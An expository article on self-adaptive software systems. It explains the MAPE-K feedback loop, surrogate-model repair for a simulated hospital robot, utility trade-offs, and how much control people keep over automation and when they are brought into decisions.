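# Self-Adaptive Systems in Human-Machine Collaboration: Design Principles and Trustworthy AI

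## What makes a system self-adaptive

A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure while running, with little or no human help, to keep meeting its goals under changing conditions. For example, a cloud service may rent extra servers during a rush of visitors, and a network of battery-powered sensors may raise its radio power when interference grows and lower it again to save the batteries. Engineers build such systems because they cannot know in advance how many visitors will come, which supplier will fail, or how bad the weather will get. Software handles most of the surprises that a human operator would deal with in an ordinary system, which changes the operator's job.

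Companies already use self-adaptation. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues invited 355 software practitioners to answer a questionnaire and received 184 valid responses from 21 countries. The paper gives the automatic scaling of cloud resources as a typical example. The researchers found respondents through their own professional networks, so the survey is better evidence of how companies use self-adaptation than of how many do.

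### The external and the internal principle

Researchers have never agreed on one definition. Weyns (2020), in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, reduces the competing definitions to two principles, both of which a system must satisfy. The external principle is that an observer can see the system handle changes and uncertainties in its surroundings, itself and its goals with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that the system has two distinct parts. The managed system does the useful work for its users, while the managing system is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings and changes the managed system when necessary. Two recent overviews, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025), repeat both principles almost unchanged. Weyns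 co-wrote the first and supervised the second, so their agreement with him is not fully independent.

The running example in Weyns's book is a health assistance service. Its managed system takes patients' vital signs, sends them to a medical service for analysis and, if necessary, calls a pharmacy or an alarm service. Several companies offer each of these services, at different prices and with different failure rates. The managing system, which plays no part in diagnosis, tracks prices and failures and switches between companies to keep the average failure rate below a threshold at the lowest cost.

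That threshold is an adaptation goal, a measurable condition that the managing system is meant to maintain. Such goals may concern configuration, performance and cost, recovery from faults, or defence against attack. People set them in machine-readable form and can change them. Changing the threshold is a small edit, but adding a new goal, such as a limit on response time, means rebuilding part of the managing system.

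### One turn of the MAPE-K loop

The standard description of a managing system is the MAPE-K loop, which monitors, analyses, plans and executes using shared knowledge. It goes back to *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), a paper by two IBM researchers. In a hypothetical example, an online ticket shop runs on four servers. Its owner has set two adaptation goals: keep the average response time below 200 milliseconds, and spend as little on servers as that allows. Tickets for a popular concert then go on sale.

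The monitor step collects raw measurements of the time each request took, the number of requests, and the load on each processor. It stores a summary of them in the shared knowledge. In this case, the summary is that the shop is receiving 900 requests a second and the four servers take 310 milliseconds on average to answer.

The analyse step takes in that summary, the two goals and a runtime model, a description of the shop that the managing system keeps up to date and uses to make decisions. The model predicts response time from the number of requests and servers. Since 310 milliseconds breaks the response-time goal, the step compares ways to meet it again. The model predicts 230 milliseconds with five servers, 170 with six and 150 with seven. Six is the cheapest number that meets the goal, so the step outputs "six servers".

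The plan step turns that choice into an ordered list of actions: starting two machines, installing the shop's software, waiting until each machine responds to a test request, and only then letting the load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, send customers to them. The order matters because changing a running system can disrupt work in progress. Weyns describes the classic precaution of changing a part only when no work is in progress there.

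The execute step takes the list and issues the commands, which change the shop. The next turn of the loop measures the result. If six servers respond in 185 milliseconds instead of the predicted 170, the managing system can correct its model.

Accounts differ a little on where analysis ends and planning begins. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a drone whose analyse step only detects that the battery is low and that something must change. The plan step then works out how to abandon the mission and land safely. Li and colleagues place the comparison of options in analysis, as in the ticket shop. The difference matters little, because MAPE-K names functions rather than software components. As Mahdavi Hezavehi points out, one component may both analyse and plan.

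The shop in the example reacts after its goal has failed. A proactive managing system would track the rise in demand and add servers before the goal fails. Weyns also requires a fail-safe mode for when no option works, for example because the cloud provider has no machines left. In this mode, the managing system falls back on a reduced service or hands the decision to a person.

### What does not count

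A timer that starts two servers every morning at nine is fixed automation, because it doesn't check whether the servers are needed or whether they helped. A rule that responds to a measurement is closer to self-adaptation. *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (Kephart, 2005), a conference talk, compares an instruction to add a processor if the workload exceeds ten per second with an instruction to keep the average response time below 200 milliseconds. The first is a rule that prescribes an action, so a system following it will keep adding processors even when the real problem is a slow database. The second is a goal, which leaves the system to find an action that achieves the result. The distinction is less clear in practice, since many of the auto-scalers that engineers call self-adaptive run on rules like the first.

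Machine learning before release falls outside the definition for a different reason. The learning ends before the system starts work. Suppose a company trains an image classifier, then releases it with fixed weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Its answers vary from picture to picture, but it would give the same answer to the same picture throughout its service. Learning becomes part of self-adaptation when it continues during operation, for instance by correcting the ticket shop's runtime model.

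A developer's software update also changes a system after release, so it needs to be distinguished from self-adaptation. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) define a system's operational design domain by the conditions for which engineers built it: the requirements it should meet, the constraints on it and the context in which it should operate. Formally, the domain is a set of points (*u*, *c*) that satisfy these conditions, where *c* is a context and *u* is the usefulness the system delivers in that context. Self-adaptation moves a system within this set, while an update, which they call evolution, changes the set itself.

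Weyns and Andersson give the example of a sensor network with three levels of radio power. When demand is low and interference slight, the managing system chooses minimum power, and the network lasts five to eight years. When demand rises to 20 packets a second, both medium and maximum power would be enough. The system chooses medium, and the network lasts three to five years. Under heavier interference, it has to use maximum power, which shortens the network's life to one to three years. In an ordinary network, an operator would make the same changes by hand. No setting delivers more than 30 packets a second. Delivering 40 may require a new mechanism, such as a choice of radio settings on each device, which developers have to supply. Weyns and Andersson also sketch a system that would extend its own domain, in an architecture they call partly speculative.

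### A thermostat, a recommender and a chatbot

A machine can satisfy the external principle but not the internal one. A plain thermostat meets the external principle because it holds a room at 20 degrees through changing weather without anyone's help. It fails the internal one because its single loop only keeps the room warm, which is the system's useful work. Counting the boiler as the managed system and the thermostat as its manager would make almost every feedback controller self-adaptive, and the term would no longer distinguish self-adaptive systems from ordinary controllers. A heating system with a second loop that detects a failing temperature sensor and switches to another does qualify, because the second loop manages how the first one works.

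A recommender system, such as the software that suggests the next film on a streaming site, is harder to classify. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) describes one whose model changes after every interaction with the user, while the interaction may also change what interests the user next. The system's behaviour changes during operation, but whether it has a managing part depends on how engineers built it. If updating after each click is how the software recommends films, the update is part of its useful work. But if separate software tracks the share of viewers who give up on a film within five minutes, and replaces the recommendation method when that share passes a limit, the system satisfies both principles.

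A chatbot with memory might store a note that a user prefers short answers, and give short answers the following week. The change lasts, but the note supplies only the knowledge component (K) of MAPE-K. The program does not measure whether short answers serve the user, compare alternatives or check the outcome against a goal. The chatbot would qualify as self-adaptive if it had an extra process that counted the user's corrections and rewrote its standing instructions when corrections became frequent. Both versions are examples of adaptation in deployment, which means any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour after release, through memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights.

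The internal principle therefore covers only systems whose source of change is in one place, where engineers can examine it. It excludes systems that may change just as much but have no such place. Kephart and Chess expected the division between the manager and what it manages to weaken over time. They wrote that the two might eventually merge into elements with well-defined behaviour but few constraints on their internal structure.

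### From relieving operators to bringing them back

Aircraft engineers were trying out "self-adaptive" flight controls around 1960, but much of the software field's research agenda comes from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's head of research, proposed computers that would manage themselves much as the autonomic nervous system manages heart rate and body temperature. That October IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to run. Kephart and Chess described the aim as freeing administrators from the details of operating and maintaining computers. They expected software to first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and later make the lower-level decisions itself.

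People would still set the goals. Kephart and Chess argued that automation would greatly reduce human error but also greatly magnify the consequences of any error in a goal. If the owner of the ticket shop types 20 milliseconds instead of 200, the managing system will rent servers all night trying to meet that target. In the 2005 talk, Kephart rejected the idea that machines would make humans superfluous, labelling it "Wrong!" *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* raised a more practical worry, that managing complexity through automation could make the administrators' work harder. Its field studies looked at how administrators rehearse changes, track the state of their systems and cope with interruptions, all of which a self-managing system would have to support.

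According to *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022), early research limited people to supplying high-level goals, and later research gave them a part in the decisions. The paper reports that practitioners prefer a third role, in which people supervise without taking part in every adaptation, because constant involvement would make them a bottleneck. This account is based on answers from 113 practitioners, which 20 researchers interpreted in working sessions at a conference, but the coded answers give it only modest support. When asked about unused opportunities, practitioners mentioned human involvement 5 times and system activities, such as autonomous operation and auto-scaling, 26 times. However, the arguments for involving people do not depend on how many practitioners mention it. Li and colleagues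 name three benefits: the system can learn what its users prefer, someone can supervise it, and each side can do the work it is better at.

### In the loop, on the loop, in a team

In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) use one scene from their own system of emergency-response drones to distinguish the possible arrangements. A drone's camera detects a person in the water, and the drone has a flotation device available to drop.

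With a human in the loop, a person makes or approves decisions at set points. A rescue drone, for example, waits for an order to fly and asks again before it drops anything. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The drone starts the delivery, and the operator can cancel it. In human-machine teaming, person and machine share information, plan together and can each direct or help the other. The drone supplies the victim's position and an estimate of how certain the sighting is. The crew may know that a boat is about to reach the victim and that a falling object would get in the rescuers' way, so crew and drone decide together whether to make the drop.

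Each arrangement has a weakness. Waiting for approval takes time that a drowning person may not have. The power to cancel helps only if the operator spots the mistake before the drop. A joint decision requires the drone's model of the scene to match the crew's understanding of it at the same moment.

Fields differ in how they use the term "human in the loop". *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* follows an older tradition in human-factors research and applies the term even when the operator mainly supervises and handles exceptions while the computer runs the control loop. Most writers on self-adaptive systems would call that person "on the loop".

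### What "trustworthy" means

Trust is an attitude people have towards a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people can trust a system that is not trustworthy. A trustworthy self-adaptive system is dependable, predictable to its users, open to correction and accountable.

A self-adaptive system is dependable if it keeps meeting its goals in the conditions engineers built it for, including after it has adapted, and fails safely outside them. Cleland-Huang and colleagues define predictability as transparency about the machine's future intentions, states and activities, so that its users can see a change coming. It cannot mean that the system always behaves the same way, because the system is designed to change its behaviour. Predictability is the hardest of the four to find in practice. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and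 Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain their own behaviour. Most of the approaches existed only as concepts, and the field had no standard way to evaluate an explanation.

A system is open to correction if people can redirect its activities and priorities and the correction holds. The drone fails this test if it restarts the drop ten seconds after the crew cancels it. Accountability requires that identifiable people answer for the goals and for the changes made in pursuit of them, and that a record shows what changed, when and why. Kephart and Chess recognised in 2003 that tracing a bad outcome back to a badly chosen goal, and correcting it, would be very hard because goals affect a system's behaviour only indirectly.

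## How the feedback loop chooses a change

Software often has only seconds to decide how to change its behaviour to meet a goal. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this decision with a simulated hospital robot whose mission has four tasks. The robot escorts a patient from the entrance to a waiting room, follows a doctor to a storage room for equipment, carries the equipment while escorting the doctor to an analysis room, and then brings the patient there. The mission succeeds if the robot completes all four tasks without a failure. The adaptation goal is a probability of success above 0.9.

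### What the robot can observe and what it can change

The managing system describes each situation by a list of features. It can only observe some of them: whether the patient and the doctor are attentive, whether they are healthy, sick or unsteady, whether they are young or elderly, where they start, the battery's charge, the mission's progress and when the mission must end. It can change the others: the robot's speed, between 30 and 100 centimetres a second, the minimum and maximum distance between the robot and the person it accompanies, and two fatigue limits. The system tells the person to stop walking when their fatigue reaches the higher limit and lets them start again when it falls to the lower one.

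The changeable settings include the walking speed of the patient and the doctor. In the simulation, the managing system sets this speed just as it sets the robot's. In a real ward, it could only prompt people to walk at the planned speed, and an unsteady or inattentive patient might not keep to it.

Fatigue matters because a robot that plans only for its own task may wear out the person beside it. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) modelled a person and a battery-powered robot together and estimated the probability that the person would become fully exhausted while the robot was still moving.

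### From a prediction to new settings

The monitor step updates the features, and the analyse step then estimates the chance that the mission will succeed under the current settings. Accurate estimates are slow to compute. The most accurate tool in the study is a statistical model checker, which simulates the mission many times with random variation and counts the successes. It took an average of 16.45 seconds per estimate, so comparing 1,000 possible settings would take about four and a half hours.

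The managing system therefore uses a surrogate model, which makes fast, approximate predictions in place of the slow simulation. Benecchi and colleagues trained theirs on 500 examples, each pairing a combination of features with the simulator's estimate of its success probability. The surrogate can predict the probability for combinations outside the training data, but its accuracy depends on how well the examples cover the current situation. If few examples combine a weak battery with a slow patient, the prediction for that combination may be far off.

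Suppose the surrogate predicts a 0.82 probability of success for an elderly patient and a half-empty battery. Any prediction of 0.9 or less starts the plan step, which looks for better settings with an evolutionary search algorithm called NSGA-II. The algorithm generates candidate settings and scores them with the surrogate on two objectives, high probability of success and low human fatigue. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives, combines and slightly alters them to make new ones, and repeats the process.

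The two objectives conflict because a patient who walks faster helps meet the deadline but tires sooner, so the search ends with a set of compromises. One might have a success probability of 0.97 and a fatigue level of 0.6, and another 0.93 and 0.4. A candidate with 0.92 and 0.5 would be discarded because the second compromise has a higher success probability and less fatigue. The managing system picks one of the remaining compromises, though the paper gives no rule for the choice. The execute step then issues the commands and stores the old and new settings in the shared knowledge.

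### Missed failures and false alarms

Sometimes the surrogate predicts failure for a mission that would have succeeded. This false alarm triggers an unnecessary change, such as slowing the robot down, which makes the patient arrive a little later. The opposite error is to predict success for a mission that will fail. Benecchi and colleagues call this a false positive because they count predicted success as the positive result, but "missed failure" is clearer. In their example, the surrogate predicts success for a new combination of speed and position although the battery is too low for the robot to finish, which could leave the patient unattended.

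A missed failure does more harm partly because the managing system treats the goal as met and does not act until a later prediction changes or the robot stops. The search also makes missed failures more likely. It looks for settings with high predicted success, and some settings score high only because the surrogate overestimates their success.

False alarms also cost money. Chen, Bahsoon and colleagues (2018), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, price both errors using rates from the contract between a service provider and its customers. In their examples, planning costs $0.345 per second of processor time, so a plan that takes two seconds costs $0.69. A mean response time half a second over the limit incurs a penalty of $0.0215. At those rates, a change would have to prevent more than 32 such penalties to pay for its planning.

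Chen and colleagues train a classifier on past intervals to predict whether adapting or leaving the system alone will cost less. The training data cannot include the result of the choice the system did not make. When the system adapted, the method assumes that without the change, performance would have stayed as it was in the previous interval. When the system did nothing, the method sets the net cost of adapting to zero. Any interval in which doing nothing lost money therefore counts as one in which the system should have adapted, even if no available change would have helped.

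The relative harm of the two errors determines how cautious the trigger should be. Let *p* be the probability of failure, *F* the harm from a needless change and *M* the harm from a failure that a change would have prevented. Acting does less harm on average when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed failure does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the managing system should act once the probability of failure passes 0.1. This matches the hospital robot's trigger of 0.9 for success, so whoever chose that value was in effect treating a failed mission as about nine times as bad as an unneeded change, provided that the changes work.

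*PRISM* (2026) applies similar reasoning to software assistants that offer help before the user asks. Its threshold for offering help depends on the estimated need and on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a miss. In its tests, the method produced fewer false alarms than simpler alternatives while catching the same share of cases that needed help.

### Repairing the surrogate

To correct the surrogate's errors, Benecchi and colleagues add a slower loop that checks the managing system's decisions. It runs in the background, so the robot does not have to wait for it.

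The loop begins with a verify step, which runs each time planning produces new settings and re-estimates their success probability with a slower reference model. The paper uses "drift" to mean that the surrogate and the reference model disagree about whether the settings meet the goal, for example when the surrogate predicted 0.94 and the reference model gives 0.78. A single wrong prediction counts as drift, even if the surrogate was wrong from the start, although the word usually means a gap that grows over time.

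The augment step then creates 50 new combinations of features close to the one where the error occurred. Benecchi and colleagues compared three ways of picking them. Random sampling spreads them evenly over the neighbourhood. Density-based sampling favours combinations that resemble the existing data. Explanation-guided sampling first finds which features influence the prediction most, using LIME, a method that approximates the surrogate around one point with a simple linear formula. It then varies those features widely and the others only a little. If the robot's speed has a strong influence and the lower fatigue limit almost none, the new examples will differ mainly in speed.

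Finally, the improve step uses the reference model to estimate the success probability of each new combination. It adds the results to the training data, then retrains the surrogate and deploys the new version.

This loop can catch a bad change, but it checks only settings that the plan step has produced. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that the robot's current settings will succeed, planning never starts and the loop doesn't detect that a change was needed.

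### What the tests found

Benecchi and colleagues ran 100 adaptation requests in each of two test cases, each starting from a situation that did not meet the goal. In the first case, the reference model was only a better surrogate, trained on 1,000 examples instead of 500. In the second, it was the statistical model checker. After the repairs, they ran the same 100 requests again.

| Sampling method | Cut in mean error, first case | Cut in mean error, second case | Gain in success rate, first case | Gain in success rate, second case |
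|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.65% | 15.81% | 6.67 points | 10.0 points |
| Density-based | 8.70% | 17.13% | 6.83 points | 10.33 points |
| Explanation-guided | 9.43% | 20.91% | 7.17 points | 11.33 points |

Error here means the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the reference model's estimate. The cuts are relative, so a cut of 20.91% would reduce an error of 0.20 to about 0.16. The success rate is the share of requests that end with settings meeting the goal.

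Explanation-guided sampling had the best averages, but its lead was small. In the first case, the methods did not differ in error by a statistically significant amount. In the second, explanation-guided sampling did significantly better than each of the other two, but the paper describes the difference as negligible in size. Most of the benefit seems to come from adding correct examples near the error, however the system picks them.

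The 6.89% and 10.88% in the paper's abstract are average gains in success rate, not reductions in error, across the three sampling methods. The first figure matches the detailed results, but the three detailed figures for the second case average 10.55, and the paper does not explain the difference.

These gains start from a low base, which the paper describes as 50 failed adaptations out of 100 requests. If that holds for both cases, explanation-guided repair raised the success rate from 50% to about 57% in the first and 61% in the second, and around four in ten changes still missed the goal. Rerunning the same requests was also an easier test than using fresh ones, because the added training examples came from near the errors that the original requests had exposed.

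The study simulated attention, health and fatigue as variables and had no human participants. The method assumes that the reference model is correct. If the simulator underestimates how quickly a sick patient tires, the repair loop will train the surrogate to make the same mistake. Benecchi and colleagues suggest keeping the reference model in line with observations of the real system, but they did not test this.

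Repairs also take time. Picking the new combinations took about one second with explanations and about a thousandth of a second at random. Labelling them takes far longer, almost 14 minutes if the 50 model checker runs of 16.45 seconds each are done one after another. The simulated missions have deadlines between 250 and 700 time units. If these units are seconds, such a repair would come too late for the mission that needed it and could help only later ones.

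A study by some of the same researchers also found that fast predictions overstate the benefit of some changes. In *Proactive self-adaptation and assurance of explainable Human–Machine Teaming*, Lestingi, Bersani and colleagues (2026) used a fast predictor to optimise 1,000 mission configurations for a healthcare robot. Slower checks confirmed an improvement in 75% of them.

### Acting before a failure or after it

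The hospital robot is proactive because its managing system acts on a forecast, whereas the ticket shop reacted after its goal had failed. Reactive adaptation needs no forecast, so it never responds to a predicted failure that would not have happened. However, Edrisi, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PANCS* that reactive adaptation works well only if the response is almost instant, which favours quick fixes over plans that would serve the system better in the long run. They list added complexity and wrong predictions among the drawbacks of acting early.

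How much those costs matter depends on the failure. According to *PRESTO* (2022), a paper on predicting disruptions, proactive adaptation is most important when recovery is expensive or slow. A failure that strands a patient is one example. The paper also notes a trade-off between early and accurate prediction. A forecast for the next minute is usually more reliable than one for the next hour, but it leaves less time to act.

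Moreno, Cámara and colleagues (2015), in *Proactive Self-Adaptation under Uncertainty*, measured the benefit of planning ahead on a test version of an auction website with up to three servers. Starting another server took between one and four minutes, depending on the experiment. The managing system could also reduce the servers' work immediately by leaving product recommendations off some pages. Every minute, it modelled how traffic might develop over the next five to nine minutes, calculated which actions to start immediately for the best expected result over that period, and carried out only those actions.

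The comparison method looked one minute ahead and ignored the time a server takes to start. The researchers tested both methods on the traffic pattern of the 1998 football World Cup website, compressed from twelve hours into 75 minutes. The method that looked further ahead produced fewer late responses and more pages with recommendations, and used fewer servers on average. Its advantage in overall score grew as servers took longer to start.

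This evidence comes from one website and one run for each start-up time. The comparison method also used a forecast, so the experiment shows the value of looking further ahead and allowing for delays. It does not compare proactive adaptation with a purely reactive system.

### Rules, learned policies and faster searches

The simplest alternative to prediction and search is a fixed rule, such as "below 11.5 volts, slow the robot to 50 centimetres a second". A rule takes almost no time to apply, and anyone can read it. But like Kephart's rule for adding processors, it can lead to the wrong action, because it would slow the robot even when that would make the robot miss a deadline. The rule's author could add exceptions for deadlines, sick patients and tired doctors, but each one makes conflicts between rules more likely.

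Machine learning can revise the rules during operation. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 109 studies and found that researchers used learning mostly to update adaptation rules and policies and to manage resources. One system in the review learns better rules for adding and removing cloud servers. Learning can also shorten the search for a change. A classifier discards options that will probably miss the goals, so the system runs its slow analysis only on the rest.

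In reinforcement learning, the managing system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. The resulting policy maps each situation directly to an action, so decisions are fast, but the system has to try some bad actions during learning to find out that they are bad. A few slow minutes are tolerable on a website, but a hospital could not let a robot leave patients in corridors while it learns. It would have to train the policy in a simulator, and the simulator's errors would carry over into the policy. Some newer systems use a language model as the planner instead.

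Search needs no such trial period, but it can be too slow. In *Efficient Self-Adaptation through Explanation-Driven White-Box Optimization*, Negri, Nicolosi and colleagues (2026) do part of the work before the system enters service by calculating how each setting affects the predicted probability of success and which settings matter most. During operation, the planner uses this information to move towards settings that meet the requirements. It then shifts each setting in small steps towards an ideal value, such as full speed, starting with the settings that affect success least. It stops when another step would push the predicted probability of success below 0.8.

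Negri and colleagues compared this method with evolutionary searches on simulated cars, rescue robots and drone teams, using 200 starting situations for each of six test cases. The success rates were similar, but the guided method's median planning time was below one second in every case, while the evolutionary searches exceeded 100 seconds in the harder ones. For a rescue robot with eight adjustable settings, NSGA-III, a relative of the hospital robot's algorithm, found no solution within the time and memory limits.

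The guided method moves towards the ideal values for as long as the prediction stays above 0.8, so it can use up the safety margin. Even a small error in the surrogate may then lead to a missed failure.

### Weights and the values in them

When goals conflict, many managing systems combine them into one number with a utility function. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a building quickly, without collisions and without intruding on people. The utility of a route is

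U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are scores between 0 and 1 for travel time, collisions and intrusion. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much each matters, and they add up to 1. Each score is 1 minus the route's cost divided by the worst possible cost, so higher is better.

The robot can take a direct route through a private and a semi-private area, or a detour that avoids both but has a blocked view along one stretch.

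| Route | Travel time: cost and score | Collisions: cost and score | Intrusion: cost and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.414, score 0.147 | 1, score 0.5 | 3, score 0 |
| Detour | 4, score 0 | 2, score 0 | 0, score 1 |

If only time and collisions count, with a weight of 0.5 each, the direct route scores 0.323 and the detour 0. With equal weights for all three concerns, the direct route scores 0.215 and the detour 0.333, so the robot takes the detour. If time and collisions keep equal weights, the robot switches to the detour when the weight on intrusion passes about 0.24. Whether that weight should be 0.2 or 0.3 depends on how much a person's privacy is worth compared with a faster and safer trip. Measuring the building can't settle this, and the people whose rooms the robot would cross may disagree with the people who configure the robot.

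Even with equal weights, the choice of route depends on a judgement about how to score each concern. Suppose an engineer gives the better route a score of 1 on each concern and the worse route a score of 0. The direct route wins on time and collisions, and the detour wins on intrusion. With the same equal weights, the direct route now scores 0.667 and the detour 0.333. The robot therefore goes through the private area, although neither the building nor the weights have changed.

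When a utility function is expressed in money, such judgements are hidden in its prices. In Moreno and colleagues' auction website, the utility is the revenue from responses minus the cost of extra servers. A page with recommendations is worth about 23 times as much as one without, and a response that takes longer than one second is worth nothing. The researchers explain why they chose these values and acknowledge that another utility function could remove their method's advantage.

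Wohlrab and colleagues show the effect of the weights by running the planner many times with different weights, grouping the resulting plans, and training a decision tree to show which choices separate the groups. A hospital could use such a tool to see how much weight on speed would send the robot through private rooms. People could also set a hard limit, such as a ban on entering those rooms, that no gain in speed could outweigh. Methods from control theory and model checking can help show that a system will stay within such limits.

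The hospital robot's search uses no weights because it keeps success and fatigue separate, which leaves the value judgement to the final choice of settings. For example, choosing 0.97 success at a fatigue level of 0.6 over 0.93 success at 0.4 means accepting a more tired patient in return for four more successful missions in every hundred. A doctor or patient could make that choice, or a software default could determine it, and the resulting settings might differ.

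## How the system decides when to involve a person

A managing system could leave the hospital robot's final choice of settings to a doctor, but that helps only if a doctor is free, understands the question and answers before the patient has to move. Like any other adaptation, then, asking a person takes time and may fail. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe three ways for a person to take part in the feedback loop. People can act as sensors by reporting what instruments miss, help choose a change, or carry it out when it involves physical work or the automatic method has failed.

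A person's behavior is harder to predict than an additional server's response time. Training, attention and ability differ between operators and, as Camara, Garlan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, also vary within one person. To decide when to involve a person, a system needs a runtime model of that person, which it can build only from what it observes.

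### What the system can observe about a person

Past performance is the most direct evidence. If an operator has completed 16 of the last 20 tasks in time, the obvious estimate for the next one is 80%, but with only 20 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A decline in performance also shows up only after the errors have happened. In jobs such as watching for intruders, hours may pass with nothing to score.

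A system can easily record response time with every click, but the measure is ambiguous. An operator may answer slowly because of fatigue, distraction or careful thought, and may answer quickly because they are alert or because they approve requests without reading them.

Workload is the share of a person's capacity that their tasks take up. Software can count the tasks waiting, but the same number may be too many for a beginner and too few for an expert. It can also ask people to rate their own workload, though answering adds a little to it. Fatigue is also hard to measure. Hours on shift are easy to record, but they affect people differently, and the simulated hospital robot's model of tiredness from walking would not show that a doctor had slept badly.

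A system can measure bodily signals, such as heart rate, eye movements and electrical brain activity, without making the person stop to answer questions. Human-factors researchers have long tried to infer an operator's condition from such data, and Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) review the methods and the origins of adaptive automation in *Human-automation interaction research*. These inferences can be wrong because heart rate, for example, rises with physical exertion as well as mental effort.

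The most important factor in this decision may be whether the person understands what is going on. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means perceiving the important elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Smith (2025) writes in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* that many of the established tests require an experimenter to pause the task and question the operator about current and future events. That works in a laboratory, but not in work such as firefighting, which can't be paused. Smith therefore studies whether bodily signals can predict situation awareness while the work continues.

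Finally, people can state preferences, such as not to be interrupted about faults costing less than $500. A stated preference is good evidence of what the person wanted at the time, but it becomes less reliable as circumstances change, and it does not show whether the person is able to help.

None of these observations directly reveals a person's state, such as "attentive" or "distracted", so a managing system can keep a probability for each possible state and update it with every new observation. The partially observable Markov decision process is one mathematical framework for doing this and for choosing actions based on those probabilities.

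The probabilities matter because even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector recognises 80% of the moments when an operator is overloaded, but also raises a false alarm in 20% of ordinary moments. If the operator is overloaded a tenth of the time, 1,000 moments will produce 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so only 31% of the alarms are correct. If the system acts only when a second detector of the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the figure rises to 64%, provided that the two make their errors independently. Often they don't, because the same event can affect both. For example, someone who has just run back from another room may have a fast pulse and answer slowly without being overloaded.

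### Who moves the task

The person decides when the machine takes over or returns a task in adaptable automation, while the machine decides in adaptive automation. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) gives an example of adaptable automation: an autopilot whose level of automation the pilot can adjust at any time.

Adaptable automation leaves authority with the person, but it depends on people knowing when they need help. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, and that the adaptable approach improves overall performance only to a limited extent. Operators are also often too busy to arrange help when it would be most useful.

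The same paper traces adaptive automation to the 1990s and gives three kinds of trigger: the state of the environment, the state of the person and performance on the task. In a car, these might be heavy rain, drooping eyelids and drifting out of the lane. Detecting rain requires no personal data, but the system would respond in the same way to a rested driver and an exhausted one. Monitoring eyelids can give a warning before anything goes wrong, but the system may misread the driver. Lane position reflects actual driving, but it reveals a problem only once the car is drifting. A machine may also hand over a task because of its own limitations, as when a drone requests human help with an unreliable sighting.

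Some adaptive systems ask for consent before they take over. This keeps the person informed, though it adds a question at a busy moment.

Another difficulty is that reassigning a task changes the person's state, which can trigger another reassignment. Suppose the machine takes over radio messages whenever a pilot's workload passes 70%. The workload falls to 60%, the machine hands the radio back, the workload rises above 70% again, and the task keeps moving back and forth. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, so that the machine takes over at 70% and returns the task only below 50%. The hospital robot's two fatigue limits work the same way.

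### Types and levels of automation

Machines rarely take over a whole job. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) describe a machine's part in a job by the type and level of automation. The type is the stage of human information processing that the machine supports: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The level is how much control the machine has over that stage.

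The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the machine decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. The rescue drone is at level 5 with a human in the loop and at level 6 with a human on the loop.

The four types correspond roughly to the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps of the MAPE-K loop, so engineers can set a different level for each step. The rescue drone might search for swimmers by itself but need approval to drop anything. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity instead of simply replacing it. A crew member who used to search the video for swimmers now checks the drone's sightings, and can make different mistakes.

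Operators who only watch an automated system tend to lose track of the situation, and researchers hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep them involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore tested various levels in a dynamic control task. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on human-automation interaction and found that the side effects of automation grew with its degree, including worse performance when the automation failed. Overseers also risk losing their skills. The pooled result concerns how much a system automates, so it doesn't show whether moving tasks back and forth between people and the system during operation would avoid the harm.

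Some human-factors researchers criticize the model of types and levels. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions fail to match real-life observations. They want the field to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. Another criticism is that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. A navigation app that recalculates the route after every missed turn is highly automated, yet the driver still decides where to go.

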